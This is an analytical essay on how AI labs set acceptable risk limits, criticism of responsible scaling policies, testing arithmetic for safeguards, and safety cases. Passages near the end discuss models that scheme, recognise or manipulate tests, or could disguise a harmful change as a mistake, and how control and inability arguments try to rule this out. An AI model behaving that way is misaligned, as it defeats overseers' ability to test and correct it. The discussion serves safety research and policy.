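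The risk from a model can change while its capabilities stay the same. Suppose 100 people a year try to make such a weapon with a model's help, the lab's safeguards stop 99 of them, and the remaining person has a one in 1,000 chance of success. The risk is then about one in 1,000 a year, ten times the limit in the example. If 1,000 people try and the safeguards stop the same share, the risk rises to about one in 100. A better filter would lower the risk without changing the model's capabilities.

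Labs have a practical reason to prefer capability thresholds. They can test a model's abilities themselves, but can only estimate how many people will try to misuse it. However, a capability threshold only determines when a lab should strengthen its safeguards. To know when those safeguards are good enough, the lab needs some idea of how much risk is acceptable.

### Who decides what is acceptable

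Khlaaf and Myers West take their account of acceptable risk from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power. Starr held that scientists can estimate how large a risk is and what would reduce it, but experts alone cannot decide how much risk people should have to accept, because that depends on public attitudes and values. He thought a technologist's role in a democracy ends once the risk is quantified, and that it is a sign of an autocratic society when experts also make the decision.

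On this view, a lab that chooses its own limit is making a decision that belongs to the public. Khlaaf and Myers West add that the labs have not stated their limits clearly. They object to claims that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" when nobody has said what counts as one or how improbable it has to be. They also reject average human performance as the standard for AI, because AI systems fail differently from people and less predictably.

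For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or 100 deaths a year in a population of a million, which is roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. Starr also proposed a design target, but Khlaaf and Myers West report it inconsistently. They equate 10⁻⁸ deaths per person per year with 0.1 deaths per million people, which would be 10⁻⁷. Either way, the target is at least 1,000 times stricter than the upper limit.

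These figures concern individual risk, the yearly chance that one particular person dies. Engineers also consider societal risk, the probability of a single event that kills many people. They need both measures to assess AI. If a catastrophe that killed everyone had a probability of 10⁻⁴ a year, each person's risk would equal Starr's upper limit. But in a world of eight billion people, the expected loss would be 800,000 lives a year, and all the deaths would come at once. Most people would presumably want a far stricter limit on such an event.

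Khlaaf and Myers West do not propose a numerical risk limit for AI, and they acknowledge that governments have not yet agreed on one. A lab that accepted their whole argument would therefore have no public limit to apply. It could publish a provisional limit for others to dispute, but technologists would still be the first to propose one.

### Campos's critique

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, a type of document then usually called a "responsible scaling policy." That October, Siméon Campos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, criticized the whole approach in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. Campos said the post drew on four to six months of reading about safety standards in dangerous industries, mainly nuclear power. Campos had also spent about ten months on AI standards committees, alongside risk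 specialists from fields such as medical devices and cars, and a few dozen hours on the policies themselves.

Campos starts from the rule that a developer has to show that its risks are below an acceptable level. A developer that cannot show this has failed, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. This is harder to show when a system is poorly understood, so gaps in understanding count against the developer.

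Nuclear power is the main example. According to the figures Campos quotes, the US regulator requires reactor designs to have a calculated core damage frequency of no more than once in 10,000 years. American utilities ask for once in 100,000 years. The best operating plants achieve about once in a million years, and the next generation should approach once in 10 million.

Campos then compared the labs' approach with ISO 31000, a general risk management standard from the International Organization for Standardization. The first column below follows the principles METR, then called ARC Evals, had proposed for the policies.

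| Question in METR's principles | What ISO 31000 asks for | What Campos found missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which dangerous abilities would make it unsafe to continue? | Criteria for how much risk, and of what type, an organisation may take | A limit that includes likelihood, and a reason to think that models below the threshold are safe |
| Which protections are necessary, and how will the lab notice warning signs? | An analysis of sources, likelihood, consequences and controls, which the organisation compares with its criteria | A systematic search for risks, including abilities that become dangerous in combination |
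| Will the lab pause if protections fall behind? | A treatment plan with named people, resources and deadlines | A level of risk that the protections have to reach |
| How can others check that the lab keeps its promises? | Regular review, and reports to the people concerned | Reports to those who bear the risk before deployment as well as after it |

Campos did not think highly of ISO 31000 either, and reported that medical device specialists considered it extremely weak. The complaint was that the labs had failed to meet even this weak standard.

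Campos ranked three failings above the rest, the first being the lack of numbers. Anthropic's policy described it as "unlikely" that models of a certain class could survive on their own in the outside world. Campos pointed out that this might mean one in 10, one in 100 or one in 1,000. If a model did survive, nobody could tell whether the company had judged badly or had bad luck. Capability thresholds had a similar problem. METR's example was a model that lets most people with a life sciences degree do as well at making a bioweapon as specialists with doctorates. Campos asked whether it would be fine if only 10% of these graduates could, which nobody can answer without a limit on the risk itself.

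The second failing was the lack of any process for finding risks that nobody had thought of. Campos mentions Chernobyl, where the engineers had not believed such an accident was possible.

Campos's third objection was to a provision in METR's guidance that Campos called the "white knight clause". It allowed a developer to continue past its own limits if it believed that less careful rivals posed an unacceptable risk. The developer first had to try other ways of stopping those rivals, and it had to tell its staff, its board and the authorities what it was doing. Campos argued that every lab considers itself one of the careful ones, so the clause would cancel the commitments just when they mattered. Anthropic's policy contained a weaker version of the clause.

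Campos also informally asked forecasters and AI safety researchers for the annual probability that an ASL-3 model would cause human extinction. ASL-3 was the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, for models close to being catastrophically dangerous. Several answers were above 1%, and the highest was 5%, given how well labs could then measure capabilities. A 5% annual chance of extinction would expose every person to a risk 500 times Starr's upper limit. But Campos does not say how many people answered or how they arrived at their figures, so the estimates show little more than how worried some specialists were.

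No catastrophe has occurred since Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, but this is weak evidence about whether the risk estimates are accurate. Even if the risk were 5% a year, the chance of getting through 18 months without a catastrophe would be about 93%.

Campos proposed that an independent body choose a panel of AI specialists, forecasters and risk managers. The panel would estimate, for example, how likely China, Russia or Iran was to steal an ASL-3 model within a year, and what might follow from the theft. It would publish its method and, where safe, its results. Campos also wanted the policies to have a humbler name, such as "voluntary safety commitments", and to admit that they were insufficient. He thought the capability tests were worth keeping to monitor risks that a proper analysis had already identified. In comments posted as simeon_c, Campos guessed that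 five people could build a solid first version of all this in six months.

### The replies

On 26 October 2023, Evan Hubinger, posting as "evhub", replied that the post was very frustrating. Hubinger works at Anthropic and had helped draft the company's policy, but does not post on its behalf. Hubinger agreed that the existing policies were insufficient but called this "not my crux". For Hubinger, the real disagreement was about whether the policies would make stronger regulation easier or harder to pass. Hubinger thought they would make it easier, and expected many more chances to regulate as AI grew in economic importance.

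Hubinger had already described the policies as pauses done right because a good policy, unlike a call for a pause, sets conditions for resuming development as well as for stopping it. Early on, a lab could rely on tests showing that a model lacked dangerous abilities. For models that might be able to seize power, the lab would need evidence from inside the model about what the model was doing. Nobody yet knew how to get that evidence, so Hubinger wanted the policies to leave an explicit blank for it.

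This argument sets a condition on evidence instead of a limit on probability. It also conflicts with Starr's view of who should decide. In another comment, Hubinger wrote that he did not trust the world's median voter to judge whether further scaling was safe and preferred "rigorous technical standards". Starr would have said that people can use technical standards to measure the risk, but somebody still has to decide how much is tolerable.

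Campos answered that Hubinger had missed the point, because the post criticised the principles behind the policies and Hubinger had defended the policies by conceding that the current versions were weak. Campos argued that if supporters could always promise a better version later, no one could criticise the approach. Campos asked for an example from any field of a framework that had improved substantially within five years. Aviation and nuclear power had taken decades to improve, and much of their progress had followed accidents.

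So far, Hubinger's view on regulation has held up better than the opposing view. The laws that GovAI traces partly to the labs' frameworks followed within three years. But California's law lets each company write its own framework, and so choose the level of risk. It is still unclear whether these laws will lead to public limits or take their place.

Paul Christiano, who had helped refine the idea of these policies and was promoting it, conceded more. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he wrote that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation and that the public should demand more safety than companies would volunteer. He thought a very good policy might cut the risk by a factor of ten, for example from 10% to 1%, but that it was reasonable to complain that a private company imposing a 1% risk of extinction was not "responsible". He also hoped for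 tests more clearly related to risk, which is close to what Campos had asked for.

Christiano still thought Anthropic's policy was much better than nothing. The ASL-3 threshold seemed to him early enough that, with a probability well over 90%, it would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe. A nuclear regulator would find that figure alarming, since it leaves room for a failure rate of several per cent, but it does show that someone sympathetic to the labs could state a probability for others to dispute.

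Another commenter objected to the request for numbers, arguing that nobody could quantify these risks in a principled way and that a wrong number would do more harm than a vague statement. The commenter said experts could list the ways they knew a system might fail, but this would only establish a minimum for the risk, not show that the risk was low enough.

Campos accepted much of this, agreeing that the first estimates would probably be overconfident, as they had been in nuclear power in the 1970s, and that labs should check them against detailed accident scenarios. But Campos argued that forecasters can express ignorance as a wide range, so an honest estimate would show how little anyone knew. Campos preferred that to a policy in which a lab called a danger "unlikely" without admitting that it did not understand its systems.

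None of these replies dismissed Campos as an outsider who didn't understand AI. Hubinger and Christiano both agreed that the policies were inadequate but argued that they were still useful. Neither gave a reason why a lab should not state an acceptable probability of catastrophe.

### How much testing a number requires

Safety engineers often express limits as safety integrity levels, or SILs, which Khlaaf and Myers West use as their example of a numerical threshold. A SIL specifies how often a protective function, such as an emergency shutdown, may fail when it is needed. Suppose a dangerous surge in pressure occurs once a year at a chemical plant, and the plant may have at most one explosion in 1,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail in at most one surge in 1,000, which is the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3.

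| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Factor by which it cuts risk | Trials without failure needed to show that a system reaches the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 | 29,956 |

The last column comes from a short calculation. If a system fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below p, testers need enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

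(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p for small p.

To show that a failure rate is probably below one in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, they need about 47,000 trials in total. A red team that makes 300 attempts and never succeeds has shown only that the failure rate is probably below 1%.

A lab can easily run 30,000 trials on some safeguards, such as a filter that blocks questions about chemical weapons, because the testing can be automated. It therefore cannot say that numbers are impossible for these safeguards. It could publish the failure rate it has demonstrated and the kinds of attack it tried.

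The trials have to be independent and representative, which is hard to achieve. Thirty thousand variations on one trick provide little more evidence than a single trial. Real attackers also look for methods the testers missed and can share any that work, so a filter with an excellent score may fail almost every time against people who know such a method. Misalignment is even harder to test for, because Anthropic accepts that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, more trials of the same kind do not help.

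A test of a safeguard also doesn't measure the risk that someone will switch it off. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap in filtering that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. The company downgraded its February verdict as a result. The contractors were probably much less dangerous than anonymous users, so the number of chats is a poor measure of harm. But suppose a filter misses one dangerous request in 10,000 when tested and is switched off for 1% of the traffic. If dangerous requests are spread evenly, about 1% of them get through, roughly 100 times as many as the test suggested. An estimate of the risk has to include such mistakes, which supports the engineers' demand that labs analyse whole systems.

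The calculation is also a problem for the critics. Testing a filter gives the failure rate of one part, but a limit on catastrophic risk applies to the whole system. Showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁸ would take 300 million trials, and nobody can run trials of human extinction. Establishing by observation, with 95% confidence, that the annual risk was below 1% would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

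Nuclear engineers cannot observe a reactor for a million years, so they calculate the frequency of core damage from the failure rates of valves, pumps and power supplies, combined in a model of how an accident could unfold. A similar calculation for AI would require an estimate for each step towards harm, such as how many people try to build a weapon, how many get past the AI model's filter and how many succeed. Some estimates would have good data behind them and others only expert judgement. The result would be useful for comparing safeguards and finding where they are weakest, but it could not justifiably be stated as precisely as the nuclear figures.

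SaferAI proposed a similar approach in 2025, in a framework by Campos and several colleagues. A developer first states how much risk it will tolerate, then translates this into pairs of measurable thresholds. One threshold in each pair is for signs of danger, such as a score on a capability test, and the other is for how strong the safeguards must be at that score. The developer still uses capability thresholds but has to derive them from a limit on risk. Deriving them still depends on the uncertain chain of estimates, though outsiders could at least see which estimate they disagreed with.

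### How Anthropic's commitment changed

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since 2023, so the policy is a good case for tracing how the argument developed. The entries below draw mainly on Anthropic's published revision history.

| Version | Date | What it meant for limits on risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promised to pause if safeguards fell behind capabilities |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Added flexibility and gave up a sixfold safety margin |
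| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added a weapons threshold and split the AI research threshold in two |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Separated the company's own plans from its advice to the industry; introduced Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold and the company's freedom to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Changed the arrangements for outside review |
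| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Contains no limit on the probability of catastrophe |

The sixfold margin, one of the few numbers in the first version, was a buffer against models crossing a threshold between tests. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead, and added that quantitative predictions might become necessary in future. This supports the commenter who thought labs could not produce principled numbers. It also supports Campos, since the company kept training models after finding that it could not demonstrate its own margin.

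Until 2026, the policy still contained an absolute standard. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised that, whatever other companies did, it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels", though it did not say what level was acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped the absolute standard, and the demand for a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm is unlikely is now among the industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. The company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

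Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, gave several further reasons. The old policy seemed to require security that could keep out the best-resourced governments, perhaps within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve this without slowing development so much that it amounted to a pause. The threat of a pause also put pressure on risk assessments, because finding that a model had crossed a threshold could do the company great damage. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements, but had felt the pressure to find that models were below the threshold.

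That is a candid admission, and safety engineers would recognise the problem. They usually address it by giving the judgement to someone independent of the developer. Anthropic instead mainly removed the automatic consequence of a finding, which makes an honest finding easier to make but less likely to stop anything.

Karnofsky argues that there is a "grey zone" in which a company can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a strong enough case that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low. Nine months later, after much more work, including a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic described a similar difficulty in February 2026, when it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for AI research. It said that ruling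 this out had become harder and that the assessment was more subjective than it would have liked.

A company would be in the grey zone if, for example, the limit on the annual chance of a catastrophe from its models were one in 10,000 and its evidence showed only that the chance was between one in 100,000 and one in 50. The company could not prove that it met the limit, and nobody else could prove that it didn't.

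Under Campos's rule, the company has failed and must stop until it knows more. Karnofsky agrees that voluntary policies cannot keep the risk low, and would have liked governments to treat AI this way. But Karnofsky argues that a company that stopped alone on such evidence would look alarmist, and its rivals would see an opportunity. The two therefore disagree less about what safety requires than about whether one company should meet that requirement when its rivals don't have to. A numerical limit would not settle that question, but it would make it obvious when a company was operating in the grey zone.

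Campos's warning about the white knight clause has largely proved correct since 2023. The idea that a careful company may continue because others will was once an exception for emergencies and is now part of the main reasoning of Anthropic's policy. But if the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and an oversight trust must approve the Risk Report. Anthropic also promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it.

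Campos had also doubted that the labs would raise their ambitions over time, and the record on that is mixed. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy weakened the promise to pause, but its Risk Reports disclose the remaining risk, which is almost exactly what Campos had asked for in 2023. Anthropic probably did not get the idea from Campos. Karnofsky says that writing up the ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 was useful inside the company, and the new reports extend that exercise.

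Anthropic has also remained willing to hold back without a fixed rule. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This counts against the suspicion that dropping the old promise meant Anthropic would never stop for safety. Still, a stated limit would have made it easier for outsiders to judge whether the pause came soon enough and when it should end.

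### Risk in words

When Anthropic introduced Risk Reports, it said the reports would "quantify risk" across its deployed models. The main claims in the August 2026 report are in words rather than numbers. For example, it describes severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour as "very unlikely" and the expected harm from known misalignment as "low". SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that the company raised one of its risk levels from "very low" to "low" after cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

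Readers can tell from such changes which way the risk has moved, but not how far it moved or how much further it could go before the company stopped. Using words instead of numbers also makes it harder to check how an argument fits together. Anthropic supports the "very unlikely" claim with four narrower ones, two of which use "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Four modest reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent, but they may be worth little more than one if they share a weakness, such as a model that recognises when someone is testing it. Even rough numbers would let a reader see how much independence the company had assumed.

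In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the size of the risk from AI depends on how developers build it and how societies govern it, and he rejects the idea that the probability of disaster is fixed. Safety engineers would agree, since their work is to change such probabilities. Setting a risk threshold also assumes that people can lower the probability, and it specifies how far they must lower it.

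The current policy uses the phrase "risk thresholds", but the thresholds it lists concern what models can do and how people use them, not how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI also leaves the acceptable level undefined when it promises to "sufficiently minimise" the risks of its most capable models. Anthropic has moved closer to its critics on who should judge. It now recommends that third parties, probably governments in the long run, decide whether a developer's safety argument is adequate. Starr would have approved of taking that decision away from the technologists. But the third parties will still have to decide how strong a "strong argument" must be, which the labs have so far not done.

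## How labs took up the safety case, and what assurance specialists objected to

Anthropic now recommends that developers present a "strong argument" that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Safety engineers have written such arguments for decades in a standard form called the safety case. AI labs and safety researchers have adopted safety cases more eagerly than hazard analysis or numerical limits. Some assurance specialists complain that these adopters use the name but omit much of the method.

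### Where safety cases came from

Companies in industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport once showed that a product was safe by following set design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on this approach, because a company could follow every rule without working out how its own plant might fail. The alternative is for the regulator to set a goal and the company to argue, in a safety case, that its system meets it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of the safety case in Britain's nuclear industry to 1965. Offshore energy companies in Britain have had to produce safety cases under regulations dating from 1992.

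In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The objective states what would count as safe enough. The scope sets out the conditions under which the case holds, such as who may use the system and for how long. The evidence includes test results, expert judgements and records, and the argument explains why that evidence shows that the system meets the objective. Reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe, so a gap in the argument counts against the developer.

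There is little empirical research on whether safety cases prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider them effective, while critics, including Nancy Leveson, think they can give false assurance. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for a case that rubber-stamps what its authors already believed. They cite British lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan.

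### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram. One common notation is Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE). A claim is a statement about the world, evidence supports the claim, and an argument explains how the evidence supports it. The following example, with invented numbers, simplifies a template for cyberattack risks that Goemans, Buhl and colleagues proposed in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024).

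Suppose a lab wants to show that its model would not make a dangerous hacker out of someone with general technical skills and no security training. Its first attempt has one claim and one piece of evidence:

- Claim: the model cannot raise a non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding flaws in the computers that run a power grid.
- Evidence: with the model's help, non-experts solved 5 of 40 hacking exercises.

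Nobody can tell from this whether the claim is true. The exercises may have nothing to do with power grids, or they may be so hard that apprentices would also solve only five. The testers may have used the model badly. The lab has left out the argument, which would be roughly that the exercises are a fair substitute for a real attack, that the model hardly helps people with them, and that it would therefore hardly help people with a real attack. Each part of that argument needs its own support.

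| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The exercises test skills that a real attack requires | Security experts match each exercise to a step in known attacks |
| The scores distinguish non-experts from apprentices | Without the model, non-experts solve 3 exercises on average and apprentices solve 16 |
| The model closes little of the gap | With the model, non-experts solve 5 |
| The testers got the best out of the model | A log of the prompts, tools and extra training they tried |
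| The testers made no serious mistakes | Outside reviewers repeat a sample of the tests |

A reader can now see that the model closes 2 points of a 13-point gap, and how much depends on the other four rows. If the lab is 95% confident in each sub-claim and needs all five, its confidence in the conclusion could be as low as 75%, or about 77% if the possible errors are independent. Goemans and colleagues treat their claims as true or false, but suggest that later versions assign probabilities and carry them through the argument in this way.

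Assurance specialists also add "defeaters", claims that express a doubt about the case. One defeater in the template is that evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks on which the model does badly. Another is that the model's users may have better training data than the testers had. Suppose an outside group trains the model further on solved exercises, and non-experts using this version solve 18. The original score of 5 is still correct, but the fourth sub-claim fails, so the main claim fails too.

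### How the idea reached the labs

In March 2024, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, asked how developers could justify the safety of advanced AI. They described four kinds of argument, which later researchers have largely kept:

- Inability: the model could not cause a catastrophe even without safeguards.
- Control: the model might be able to, but the safeguards would stop it.
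- Trustworthiness: the model could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as people want.
- Deference: other AI systems, which people have reason to trust, judge the model to be safe.

Britain's AI Security Institute started a research programme on safety cases that summer. Its *Safety cases at AISI* lists the kinds of evidence its researchers expected, including mathematical arguments, the failure of a well-motivated red team, and facts about the company's internal organisation. The institute also warned that nobody could yet build full safety cases for models much more advanced than those of the time.

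Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI followed in October 2024 with an account of how companies and regulators might use safety cases. Researchers at the centre and the institute published the cyberattack template a month later. In *Safety Cases* (2025), Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argued that such cases could help demonstrate safety to decision-makers and support the promises companies had made in Seoul. The institute's researchers also worked on more specific sketches, including the AI control case that Mylius later examined with STPA.

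Safety engineers influenced this work. Goemans and colleagues say that their structure draws partly on earlier templates for autonomous vehicles by Bloomfield, Khlaaf and others, and they thank Bloomfield for comments. Bloomfield and Khlaaf, who later criticised the labs, had therefore helped to shape one of the best-developed examples.

Labs differ in how far they have adopted safety cases. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a safety case before the company releases a model that has reached one of its "critical capability levels". OpenAI wants structured safety documentation during training but treats full safety cases as an aspiration. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports instead.

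Researchers have the best methods for inability arguments, which claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. But Google DeepMind deems a model below all of its critical levels acceptable without a safety case. It requires one only after a model reaches a critical level, when the lab can no longer make an inability argument. Buhl and colleagues had warned in 2024 that control and trustworthiness arguments did not yet have well-established methods.

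Buhl and colleagues also wanted a safety case to justify the lab's framework, not just prove that the lab had followed it. For instance, the case would have to show why a model just below a threshold is safe enough to release. A lab that writes no case for such a model never has to make that argument in full.

### Safety through a system's life

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, of the University of York, approve of bringing safety cases to AI and of much of the testing behind the existing sketches. They mainly object that AI researchers write cases to justify releasing a finished model, whereas engineers start one at the beginning of a project and maintain it until the system is retired.

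They compare this with aircraft engines. An engine maker fires birds at an engine before selling it, but the test is a small part of the argument for safety, which mostly concerns decisions the engineers made during design. An AI lab could similarly record why it removed certain biology papers from the training data, or why it rejected a design that would have made the model's reasoning harder to read. If it starts the safety case after training, it can only test the trained model and add safeguards.

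Some of the literature already covers this. Buhl and colleagues call a safety case a "living document". They tell developers to sketch the intended argument during development, use it to decide which safeguards they need, and keep records to use as evidence. After release, developers should check the case against experience. For example, if the case assumes that a model refuses harmful requests at a certain rate, they should measure the actual rate. They should also update the case when someone finds a new way around the safeguards. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this passage but find it brief. They also find that Hilton and colleagues discuss steps during development without much detail.

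The cyberattack template explicitly focuses on deployment, though it includes monitoring after release and a procedure for revising the case. A footnote says that assurance about earlier decisions, such as whether to train a model, also matters. The York paper is therefore right that the worked examples concentrate on deployment, but researchers were aware of the other stages of a system's life.

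Feakins and colleagues also object to Hilton and colleagues' idea of a separate "pretraining safety case", because splitting up the process could hide how its stages affect each other. This objection is less convincing, since traditional safety cases also contain analyses of separate components, as the York paper itself says. A pretraining case would do no harm if somebody then showed how it fitted with the others. The danger is that each team would finish its own part and assume that someone else had checked the whole.

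The complaint about timing applies more strongly to the labs than to the researchers. Google DeepMind says it applies safeguards throughout a model's life and assesses risk at various points, but its current framework requires the remaining risk of misuse to be acceptable only for external deployment. For models that could speed up AI research, the requirement also covers high-risk internal deployment but excludes "further development". The company could therefore continue training a model past a critical capability level before it had to produce a safety case, although separate security requirements would apply.

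That is a serious omission, because a company's own agents can do damage before release, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. OpenAI's call for documentation during training is closer to what the York researchers want.

### Weak notation and borrowed terms

Feakins and colleagues found a gap in the cyberattack template itself. The template covers familiar attacks with a chain of explicit arguments, much like the example above. But it also has to deal with new kinds of attack, which nobody can test for in advance. There it attaches three pieces of evidence directly to the claim that the model poses no such risk:

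- a plan for monitoring the model and the wider threat;
- a protocol for revising the safety case when something new turns up;
- a protocol for taking the model offline in an emergency.

The missing argument would be that the lab will notice a new kind of attack and withdraw the model before it does unacceptable harm. Writing this argument down makes it easy to see that its weak point is timing. If monitoring takes two days to reveal an attack and withdrawal takes another six hours, the lab needs 54 hours. An attack that does unacceptable harm within 24 hours would defeat the argument, even if all three plans exist and work as described.

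Goemans and colleagues knew about this weakness. The defeaters they list include that harm may come faster than anyone can respond and that companies have strong incentives not to shut a model down. They leave both for a fuller case to resolve. The criticism is therefore fair, and it goes beyond how the diagram is drawn, because writing out the missing argument would have shown what the lab needed to measure. But the example isn't typical of the template, most of which does contain arguments.

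The York paper also makes some weaker complaints about borrowed terms. It objects to a suggestion by Clymer and colleagues that regulators turn safety arguments into hard standards, arguing that safety cases were meant to replace rigid rules. But Buhl and colleagues offer a sensible version of the same suggestion, in which regulators could use safety cases for the newest models, learn which practices work, and then write those practices into rules for later models of similar ability. Older industries also combine safety cases with standards, and the York researchers themselves want more standards for AI.

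Feakins and colleagues are more convincing when they describe how misunderstandings spread. In a 2025 paper on safety evaluations, Bowen and colleagues took a British defence standard to mean that developers can stop testing once they have confirmed one compelling safety case, but the Ministry of Defence expects people to keep reassessing equipment until it leaves service. Feakins and colleagues suspect that this misreading may have come from the AI literature, but they cannot show that it did.

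### Does the rationale fail?

The York paper also challenges one reason for using safety cases. Clymer, Buhl and their colleagues recommend them partly because dangerous industries already use them. Feakins and colleagues reply that this reason holds only if AI researchers also adopt the methods those industries rely on. If they adopted none of those methods, the industries' record would be no reason to trust an AI safety case.

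This argument is logically sound, but its condition has not been met. The York researchers themselves say that every article they surveyed draws on safety-critical methods or literature in some form. Goemans and colleagues use CAE, defeaters and standard ways of breaking down a claim, and they mention hazard analysis as possible support for the list of risks. The record of safety cases in other industries therefore gives AI safety cases some support, though less than it would if labs also did the hazard analysis and the work during design. That record doesn't deserve much weight, however, because there is little evidence of how well safety cases work anywhere.

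Feakins and colleagues offer an example of their own in Goal Structuring Notation, another common way of drawing a safety case. The top goal is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The argument below it addresses two hazardous events: deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and help with weapons of mass destruction. It covers development, deployment and the period after deployment for each event, and this layout makes it harder to leave out a stage. But the evidence is published research, not results for a particular system, so the example does not show that a lab could complete such a case.

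Their example of reducing the risk from weapons knowledge has a different weakness. They accept that a developer cannot remove every dangerous fact from the training data, and suggest further training based on human ratings, followed by "deliberative alignment", which trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Both methods change the model that holds the dangerous knowledge. Bloomfield and Rushby compared this arrangement to a fox guarding a henhouse, and would want a safeguard separate from the model. Assurance specialists evidently disagree with each other about good practice for AI.

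None of the researchers the York paper criticises seems to have published a reply, though that is weak evidence of what they think of it.

### Confirmation bias

A safety case may worsen confirmation bias, because its writers set out to show that a system is safe. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a group that works on AI control, has raised this objection to safety cases for AI, and expects that having to argue for a model's safety would harm researchers' judgement. In a 2025 post, Greenblatt proposed that companies publish risk reports instead.

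Greenblatt also doubts that companies will produce safety cases that give high assurance. Less demanding cases might still influence what companies do, but Greenblatt expects the effects to be fairly small, especially at less responsible companies. The York researchers, by contrast, want labs to write better safety cases. Anthropic's decision in 2026 to publish Risk Reports fits Greenblatt's preference, though there is no evidence that the post influenced it.

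Feakins and colleagues think that Greenblatt's complaint about bias is really about badly made safety cases. They say a good safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, so the team doesn't start with a conclusion. That is too optimistic, because a team that spends two years building an argument for safety may be even more attached to it than one that spends two weeks.

Khlaaf and Myers West also answer that assurance specialists dealt with confirmation bias long ago by introducing defeaters. Defeaters give the people who write a case a place to record doubts, but somebody still has to think of the doubts and take them seriously, and the writers may be the wrong people for that.

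Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is a useful test. The company published it to show that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The reasoning is simple:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
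3. It therefore cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

DeepMind's researchers listed several defeaters themselves. A team that included Bloomfield then examined the case and found more. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that step 1 relies on the claim that people under normal workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally stealthy. The safety case supports this claim with little more than an analogy to human employees.

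Barrett and colleagues offer two counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update disrupted 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, one change got past the ordinary controls without any need for stealth and reached a system that could do great damage.

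The CrowdStrike and Knight Capital incidents were both accidents, so they do not directly show what a scheming model could do. But a model trying to cause such an outage could presumably submit a similar change and let it pass for a mistake. CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss falls short of the $1 billion minimum the reviewers adopted for severe financial harm.

On step 2, the reviewers found that the test results gave moderate support to the claim that the model did badly on the company's stealth tests, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack stealth in actual use. They praised the case as unusually explicit and thanked the company for publishing it. That openness made it possible to find the problem in step 1. The company's own list of defeaters had not resolved that problem, so writing down defeaters only partly corrects for confirmation bias.

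### Risk cases

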